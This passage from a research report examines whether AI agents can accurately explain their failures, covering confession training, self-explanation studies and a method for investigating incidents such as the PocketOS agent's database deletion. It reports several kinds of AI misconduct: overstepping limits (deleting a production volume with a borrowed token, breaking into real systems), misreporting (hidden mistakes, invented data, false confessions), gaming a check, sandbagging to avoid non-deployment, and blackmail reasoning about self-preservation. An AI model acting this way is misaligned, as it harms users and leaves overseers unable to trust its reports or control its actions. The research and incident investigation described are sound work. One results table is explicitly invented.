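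Neither kind of answer requires the agent to check its records. Alnasser and colleagues found that models apologised to, praised or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of their replies to a challenge, but kept their original claim unchanged in 65%. They abandoned the claim in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in only 1.5%. Models differed greatly in how often they abandoned the claim, with GPT-5.2 doing so in 0.8% of replies and the small model DeepSeek 7B in 40%.

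Researchers have measured overclaiming by agents in thousands of runs, but no known study has measured how often agents confess when accused of failures they didn't commit. Alnasser and colleagues studied answers to questions, where a model has no record of actions to consult. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had conceded were wrong, but for 56 of them the records didn't show what had happened, so the concession alone wasn't enough to establish that the claim was wrong.

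The PocketOS agent did delete the database, so its confession was right about the main event, though it may have overstated the details. "I violated every principle I was given" covers all of the agent's instructions, but nothing in the published answer shows that it had checked any beyond the two it quoted. In that respect, the confession is similar to an agent's claim that it reviewed every file when it had opened only some of them.

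## Can models be trained to report their failures accurately?

Most of the explanations described so far came from models that were not specifically trained to give accurate ones. Since late 2025, several research groups have tried such training. Some train a model to report which instructions it broke, which improves its compliance reports. Others train it to give a causal explanation by identifying which part of the prompt changed its answer.

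### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. The model answers the user as usual. A system message then asks it for a report on that answer, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report has three parts:

- a list of all the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
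- an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls

During training, another model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, whether its analysis is accurate and whether it covers the uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can earn a reward for admitting it without losing any for its answer. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* says the researchers used the confession step 25% of the time. It also warns that confessions could become less reliable if a company used them to train away bad behaviour, since a model that hides its violations would then do better.

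The scoring model isn't told whether the answer complied, so a false report could fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect training to favor honest reports. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while cheating fools the grader 50% of the time. Cheating then earns more reward on the task. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and the scoring model can easily check its account. If an honest report convinces the scoring model more than half the time, it earns more reward than a denial that works half the time.

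OpenAI tested this idea with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. As training went on, the grader missed more of these failures in the main answers. The same grader scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

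### What the 4.4% counts

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%. This is the number of responses in which the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess, as a share of all responses, including those in which it complied. Quartz misreported the figure as the share of violations that the model fails to confess, which can be much higher. For example, a model that broke an instruction in 20% of its responses and had a false-negative rate of 4.4% would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

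*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states invented information as fact.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore left about 7% of its hallucinations unconfessed. It also confessed falsely after about a fifth of its sound answers, and about a fifth of its confessions were false. These shares are approximate because the published figures add up to 95.3%. The model confessed to at least half of its violations in all but one of the 12 evaluations.

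OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed violations to confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This makes deception less of a concern, but a confused agent can still report its failures inaccurately. If the PocketOS agent had mistaken its belief about the staging volume for a fact, it could have sincerely reported that it had not guessed.

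It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, it usually reported this correctly even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the behaviour as a failed objective and less likely to say it was unsure. A model that had only learned to check its work more thoroughly would improve in the same way.

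Models without this training can also make false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been partly true, since a model can invent citations without being trained to.

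Training a model to admit one kind of fault can make it more likely to admit others. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then confess them. The models became more likely to reveal a hidden objective in sabotage tasks, even when the prompt pressed them to conceal it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) objects that this method and OpenAI's both change the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, which could make it worse at that work. It instead trains an adapter for honest reporting, a small add-on that stays switched off until the model has finished its answer.

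Adapters can also produce false reports. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) built an adapter that detected all seven behaviours researchers had implanted in models. An earlier adapter missed some of them, and in those cases it consistently reported behaviours the model didn't have. The new adapter roughly halved the rate of these false reports but did not eliminate them.

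Confession training was a small proof of concept, and the problem it addresses persists. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why a confession restates instructions

A confession repeats instructions because OpenAI asks for them. Readers need to know the instructions to judge whether an answer complied, so quoting them in a confession is useful, unlike parroting.

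A confession also covers the instructions that the model followed. In the chef example, the model reported that it had fully complied with the request to describe a new sport but not with the word counts. The PocketOS agent quoted two rules and then said it had broken every principle it was given. OpenAI's format would have required it to go through its rules one by one, including the plainly worded ones, so emphasis should have had less influence on which rules it mentioned. The agent might also have reported the borrowed token, if it had recognised an unstated instruction not to use credentials for purposes their owner hadn't intended.

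If a model trained this way began restating its instructions in ordinary conversation as well as in requested reports, it might do so whenever a user asked what went wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

A confession can score well without explaining why the model broke an instruction. In the chef example, the model reasoned before answering that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. This reasoning may explain the failure, but OpenAI's paraphrase of the confession mentions only that the model tried and failed.

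Barak and colleagues found a clearer case in a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The prompt states that the model will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training, but when the researchers read them, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases. In these, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

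The researchers also gave confessions to a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of misbehaviour. The monitor was often worse at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer when it used the confession than when it used the original model's step-by-step reasoning. This didn't surprise the researchers, because confessions are about wrongdoing, not influences. They also note that a confession might answer the questions in its format but miss something nobody thought to ask about.

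Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may confess more accurately if it has access to the activations from its original answer, but they had not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own answers than on another model's.

### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

To train a model to give causal explanations, researchers need to know what caused its answers. They can find these causes by planting cues like those described earlier and recording whether each cue changed the model's answer. They then train the model to say what would happen if the cue were removed.

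This training can make its own lessons out of date, because it may also change how the model behaves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, limited this drift in Qwen3-8B by training it to minimise the sum of two quantities:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The second term measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that movement. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, so the researchers could check whether its explanations described the trained model or the original one, whose behaviour had supplied the training examples.

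Guo and colleagues tried this on three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions with a hint, judging people's conduct in online posts, and refusing requests depending on the user's stated role. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases respectively. They call this introspective coupling. It disappeared when they set λ to zero and let the behaviour drift freely.

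The labels could also come from a different model. The researchers replaced Qwen's labels with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, while still holding Qwen's behaviour near its starting point. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still matched its own behaviour better than they matched either set of labels.

### From a prediction to an explanation

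A user who asks an agent "why?" usually hasn't pointed to a cue for it to consider. The agent has to bring up the cause itself, which seems harder to teach.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, compared the two tasks in Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted a stray word or somebody's opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. They scored each model on the correlation between whether the insertion changed its answer and whether its output indicated that it had. A score of 1 means the two always matched, and 0 means they were unrelated.

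Supervised fine-tuning on correct yes-or-no answers taught the models to detect influence. Llama's score for stray words rose from −0.013 to 0.537. But the same models still failed to mention the influences when the researchers asked them to explain their answers. They often gave generic replies, such as that the word "does not affect my decision".

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own attempts. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had mattered or left out one that hadn't. With this training, the scores for explanations reached 0.536 in Llama and 0.404 in Qwen for stray words, and 0.664 and 0.607 for opinions. If a model's errors were evenly split, 0.664 would mean that it was right about 83% of the time. (The paper gives exactly the same two scores for opinions under supervised fine-tuning, which may be a copying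 error.)

Cheah and colleagues also checked for parroting. A model could earn the reward by copying large parts of the prompt into its explanation, since the copied text would probably include the insertion. They measured the share of words in each explanation that also appeared in the prompt and found no significant increase in the cases where the model correctly named an influence. The explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence.

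However, the researchers recorded which insertions mattered before training and did not update that record afterwards. They acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from the model's decisions shifting towards it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe training in self-description as making a model's statements about itself consistent with its behaviour. Training can do this by changing either the statements or the behaviour. Changing the behaviour would make later explanations more accurate, but it would not show why the model acted as it did before.

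*Would this change your answer?* used more varied training data, taken from its investigations of unexpected behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on more than 36,000 examples each, to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have altered what they did. In a separate experiment, they trained the same models to answer an open "why?" question with a full report of the causes and the evidence for them. They then tested the models on planted opinions and hints, which the training had not included.

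| Model after training | Question | Blamed the opinion when it mattered | Blamed the opinion when it didn't | Blamed the hint when it mattered | Blamed the hint when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes or no | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Open "why?" | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes or no | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open "why?" | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

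Training on yes-or-no questions helped both models. The smaller one had previously said yes to almost everything. But after training on open questions, the smaller model went from almost never blaming the cue to often blaming it, whether or not the cue had mattered. This would have looked like a great improvement in a test that included only cases where the cue mattered. The larger model learned, to some extent, to tell when the cue had mattered, and its overall accuracy rose from 59% to 68%.

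The results were also mixed for unexpected behaviour that the models had not seen in training. The new explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### How far the training transfers

Accurate explanations of familiar cases would be of limited use, since people tend to ask about failures they didn't expect. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested whether training in faithful self-explanation generalizes, using two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. The models classified short texts, for example as positive or negative, then explained each answer by naming the most important word, blanking it out of the text or editing the text to reverse the answer. An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the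 model's answer.

To create training examples, the researchers removed each word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. Training on these examples raised the larger model's score for listing words in the sentiment task from 14.0% to 25.5%, and its score for editing the text from 30.3% to 59.5%. The score for listing words is low partly because the model could list only one word. Even the researchers' own one-word examples changed the answer only 30.4% of the time.

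Training on one style of explanation often improved the others. For instance, a model trained to list important words also became better at editing a text to reverse its own answer. The improvements carried over less strongly to new tasks, and did so reliably only for listing words. Training on sentiment raised word-listing scores on two unfamiliar tasks by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points.

The later studies had similarly uneven results. Cheah and colleagues' models did well on unfamiliar sets of questions, scoring up to 0.691, but much worse on an unfamiliar type of cue. Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on stray words, but training on opinions didn't help it with stray words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. The yes-or-no training in *Would this change your answer?* transferred more widely, both to planted cues and to prompts from a new source, possibly because its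 examples were more varied.

None of these studies trained an agent specifically to explain its own failures over a long session. Guo and colleagues used a single type of cue for each model, Doi and colleagues used short texts, and few of the main prompts in *Would this change your answer?* came from agent transcripts. An agent that deletes a database may have read hundreds of files and messages, any of which could have contributed to the deletion.

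### Learning about itself or about models in general

A model could do well on these tests without learning anything about itself in particular. If it learned that language models tend to follow users' opinions and favour the first item on a list, it could apply that knowledge to its own transcript as an outsider would.

*Would this change your answer?* supports this objection. After training on the same examples, two small models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. Both Qwen models also performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts. The researchers give two reasons for caution. Privileged access may be fragile, since an earlier experiment found it in the same two small models on a narrower task. Varied data may also require more training before this advantage appears, because a model must first learn how it generally behaves.

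Guo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They taught Qwen answers to questions full of nonsense words, but gave it no explanations of those answers. Qwen then described how a hint affected its answers to these questions with 90.5% accuracy. A version that had the same explanation training but had never learned the answers could predict them only at chance, so general knowledge about language models would not have been enough.

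The two findings may be compatible. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the model had to say what it would have answered without the hint. It could do this by working out the answer again while ignoring the hint, whereas a different model doing the same would arrive at its own answer. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues transplanted activations from one prompt into another, the effects on the model's answer and on its explanation had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the model used much of the same processing for both.

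A model can feasibly rework its answer to a multiple-choice question. It would be much harder for an agent to work out, without rerunning the task, what it would have done over dozens of steps without one rule, especially if the software has since removed some of its earlier thinking.

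## How can an agent's explanation be tested?

An investigator with a complete record of a failed session can remove one of the agent's rules and run the session again to see what changes. The investigator can also check the agent's account of events against the record and compare it with an outsider's account.

Guidance on investigating agents is new, and little of it has a track record. AI Investigations' *First Hours* is a playbook for the first four hours after an agent causes harm, and its maintainer says it still needs testing in real incidents. *Model Incrimination* describes a method that researchers have tried on six artificial cases. They read a model's reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did, then changed its environment to test them. Nobody knew the true causes, so the researchers looked for agreement among several independent experiments.

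### Saving the record

*First Hours* advises investigators to cut off the agent's access first, by revoking its tokens and passwords at the services it uses. They should then pause the session instead of closing it, since closing it may destroy the context. They should not yet ask the agent why it acted, because its answer can contaminate both the record and their own memory of events. Waiting to ask also keeps the agent from copying a first explanation into later ones. The people involved should write down what they remember before reading the agent's account. Crane's description of the agent's motive, for example, may have come from the agent's answer.

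tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Runbook* (2026) recommends saving the evidence within 15 minutes of declaring an incident. This includes the system prompt, the conversation, every tool call with its result, the exact version of the model, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Software often requests a model by a general name, and the company behind the model can change which version that name refers to. An investigator who saved only the name might rerun the session on a different model without realising it.

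*If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds a snapshot of the file system to the list. Even with a snapshot, a rerun may differ from the original run if the agent used outside services that have since changed. The post suggests using a language model to simulate those services' replies.

Users may not be able to save everything themselves. Crane had his own rule files, but he would probably have needed Cursor's help to get the full system prompt and any hidden reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep such information and give it to investigators on request. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed that outside researchers investigate serious incidents. These researchers would need complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face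 incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Rebuilding the sequence

Next, the investigator should use the logs to list, in order, what the agent read, what it did and what each tool returned. Ezell and colleagues divide possible causes into three groups, which can help the investigator decide what to include. System factors include the model's training and its system prompt. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. In the PocketOS case, an instruction to keep going until the task was done would be a system factor, the token's excessive permissions would be a contextual factor, and the belief that the volume belonged only to staging would be a cognitive error.

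*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that a review should also cover the decisions of the organisation that deployed the agent, as aviation investigations do. An agent's transcript wouldn't show why someone left a powerful token in an unrelated file.

The investigator can use this sequence to mark each claim in the agent's later explanation as supported, contradicted or impossible to check. For example, the investigator can easily check "I did not verify the volume" against a list of commands, but may be unable to check "I wanted to fix the credential mismatch" if the agent's reasoning is missing.

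### Questioning copies of the session

The investigator can now make several copies of the saved session and ask each one a single question. The question should be neutral and leave out the broken rule, since the agent could otherwise quote it from the question. It should also ask for something testable. The investigator could ask, "What are the most likely causes of the deletion? For each one, point to the step that supports it and name a change that would have made the deletion less likely."

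Separate copies matter because one exchange can alter the next. In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The investigators had paused the transcripts at various points and asked the models what they were doing. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the investigators presented the question as a private note. When it acknowledged possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgment 56% of the time.

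An investigator who asks 20 copies of the agent can count how often each cause comes up. AI Investigations summarises this approach as "findings are rates, not facts". A cause that appears in 18 of the 20 answers is a stable part of the agent's account, but it may still be wrong.

A good hypothesis makes a prediction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code and save its changes. Many existing errors in the code blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors, and it often mentioned in its reasoning how much work the fixes would be. If the model was avoiding work, it should have used workarounds less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did.

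The investigator should also give the transcript to a different model and ask the same question, replacing only "you" with "the agent". If this model gives the same explanation, the original agent's account shows no special self-knowledge, as in the earlier tests for privileged access. If the explanations differ, the investigator can test which one better predicts what happens in reruns.

Researchers can also ask the same model to judge the behavior as an outside reader. In a study by Aditya and Gerson, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's funding email and discovered that the company's main customer was using its product for mass surveillance. In some runs, the model added a warning to the investors. The researchers then asked it to rank its possible motives, either as the agent that had just acted or as a reader of somebody else's transcript. It put human rights first in both roles, so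 the ranking provided no evidence that the agent knew something an outside reader didn't.

Outside models can help diagnose agents' failures. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model chose one step and proposed a different action for it. The researchers restored the session to that step, made the change and let the original agent continue five times. They also reran the session with the agent's own action to see how often it would have succeeded anyway. Suggestions from the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over those unchanged reruns. The study did not compare these diagnoses with explanations from the agents that had failed.

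### Running the agent again

None of these interviews shows how a rule's wording affects the agent. The investigator needs to run the experiment that is missing from the published research to find that out.

Suppose that "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" was in PocketOS's rule file and that the full session survived. The investigator would create an isolated copy of the agent's environment, with a dummy storage service in place of Railway and no working credentials. The investigator would then restart the agent from just before it decided to delete the volume and give it one of five versions of the rule.

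| Version | Text in the rule file | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| As written | NEVER FUCKING GUESS! | How often the behaviour occurs when nothing has changed |
| Lower case | never fucking guess | The effect of the capitals and exclamation mark |
| No swearing | NEVER GUESS! | The effect of the swear word |
| Removed | No rule about guessing | Whether the rule affects the agent at all |
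| Irrelevant rule added | NEVER FUCKING GUESS! and NEVER FUCKING USE TABS! | Whether emphasis is enough to get a rule quoted |

The rest of the context, including the rule's position in the file, should stay the same. If the agent quoted the rule in its reasoning before the restart, the investigator has to change the quotation too, or the removed rule will still be in the context.

The experiment's two outcomes need different starting points. To measure harmful actions, the investigator starts each run just before the decision and counts the runs in which the agent tries to delete the volume. To measure quotation, the investigator starts each run just after the original deletion, asks the neutral question and counts the answers that repeat the rule. Starting after the deletion keeps the record of it identical in every run, so only the rule differs.

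Asking for explanations only in the runs where the agent deleted the volume again would be a weaker test, because there might be only a dozen such runs for each version and the agents in them might have done different things. These explanations are still a useful check, because starting after the original deletion forces the agent to explain an action it might not have taken under the new wording. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *Thought Branches*, a study of models' reasoning. Artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with letting the model generate new text and selecting the runs that had the desired property.

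The unchanged version matters because the original failure may have been partly bad luck. When Canale and Soulis selected their test cases, they started with 78 failures from tasks that the agent had failed at least twice in three attempts. In 16 of these 78 cases, the agent succeeded in at least two of five reruns with nothing changed. Before making any change, the researchers also confirmed that each restored session reproduced every recorded tool result exactly.

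The point from which a rerun starts can also affect the result. Anthropic's investigators inserted a reminder telling Claude Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Similarly, an agent that has already found a token and planned a deletion may carry on however the rule is worded. Also restarting from before the agent searched for the token would show whether the wording matters more at that stage.

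### What counts as quoting the rule?

An answer can copy a rule exactly, drop a word or paraphrase it. The investigator should decide how to score these cases before looking at the results. Ignoring case and punctuation in the comparison keeps the test fair to the lower-case rule, and the investigator can record separately whether an answer kept the capitals.

Consider the invented rule "Never delete a volume without checking what it contains", which has nine words. An agent might answer, "I deleted a volume without checking what it contains." Three simple measures would score this as follows:

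- **Longest shared run:** The answer repeats seven of the rule's words in a row, from "a volume" to "contains", for a score of 7 ÷ 9, or 78%.
- **Shared three-word sequences:** The rule contains seven overlapping sequences of three words, and five of them appear in the answer, for a score of 71%. This measure also works when an answer quotes a rule in pieces.
- **Edit distance:** This is the smallest number of words one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the closest part of the answer into the rule. Here, replacing "I deleted" with "Never delete" takes two changes, for a score of 1 − 2 ÷ 9, or 78%.

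The paraphrase "I should have looked inside first" would score 0% on the first two measures and close to 0% on the third. Two people could label a sample of answers as copying or paraphrase without knowing which version of the rule the agent had read. The investigator would then choose the cut-off that best matched their labels and apply it to the remaining answers.

Short rules are harder to score because an agent might write an ordinary sentence like "I should never guess" without copying anything. The runs with the rule removed show how often this happens. Scores are also hard to compare between rules of different lengths. "Never guess" matches all of the version without swearing, but only two of the three words in the original. It would be fairer to have people judge whether each answer quotes an instruction, or to check both sets of answers for the same two words. The original and lower-case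 versions don't have this problem because they contain the same words.

### An example with invented results

Suppose the investigator runs each version 100 times from each starting point. The invented figures below compare the rule as written with the lower-case version.

| Outcome | As written | Lower case | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to delete the volume | 12 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 1 point | −7.8 to 9.8 points |
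| Quoted the rule | 70 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 45 points | 32.6 to 57.4 points |

A 95% interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. If the investigator repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain it. A standard approximation is:

interval = (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. For the deletions, the square root is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100 + 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 100), or about 0.045. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.8 points on either side of the 1-point difference. For the quotations, the margin is 12.4 points.

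With the same deletion in the record, capitals and an exclamation mark made the agent much more likely to quote the rule, probably by between 33 and 57 percentage points. Salience therefore contributed to the repetition, but it wasn't the only cause, since a quarter of the answers quoted the rule even when it was in lower case.

The result for deletion is much less informative. The interval includes both a reduction of 7.8 points, which would prevent about 70% of the deletions that occur with the lower-case rule, and an increase of 9.8 points. The experiment found no difference, and a very large one is unlikely, but capitals may still have affected what the agent did.

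Detecting smaller effects would take many more runs. If capitals really halved the deletion rate from 12% to 6%, an experiment with 100 runs per version would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 350 runs per version, and narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,000.

Extra runs also can't show whether the result applies to other failures, because they all start from the same session and only measure how this agent behaves at that point. According to Anthropic's review, repeated answers from the same points in a transcript are highly correlated, so collecting more of them adds little precision. To find out how agents generally treat emphatic rules, researchers would have to repeat the comparison across many failures and calculate the interval from how much the results vary between failures, instead of pooling all the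 runs.

A striking difference is also more likely to appear by chance when four altered versions are compared with the original than when only one is. The investigator should therefore name the main comparison in advance.

### Testing the causes the agent gave

The five versions test the effect of the rule, but the agent may also have named other causes. The PocketOS agent said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. To test this, the investigator could add a label to the information the agent saw, stating that the volume held production data. If the agent then stopped trying to delete the volume, the missing information mattered. The investigator could also remove the borrowed token, which the agent never mentioned, and see what the agent did instead.

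Such tests can contradict a stated reason. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which models blackmailed people and sometimes mentioned self-preservation in their reasoning. They regenerated the reasoning from different points and found that the sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. In Aditya and Gerson's study, Kimi K2.5 cited investor protection and legal compliance more often than ethics when it had to justify its changes to the email. But removing the ethical problem from the company's documents lowered the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change.

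A change to the context can also mislead the investigator. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. The researchers suspected that the model had misunderstood what the user wanted. They added a sentence asking for its best performance, but it still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, which seemed to count against that explanation. The model's reasoning showed that it had read the added sentence and argued its way around it. More thorough changes to the instructions reduced the figure to 6.3%.

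Testing one factor at a time can hide its effect, as Chidichimo found with redundant messages. When Aditya and Gerson changed the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden, the rate of warnings fell only from 65% to 59%. After they removed several other reasons for a warning, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. Capitals and swearing could also mask each other, since either might be enough to make a rule stand out. A sixth version that read "never guess" would show the effect of removing both.
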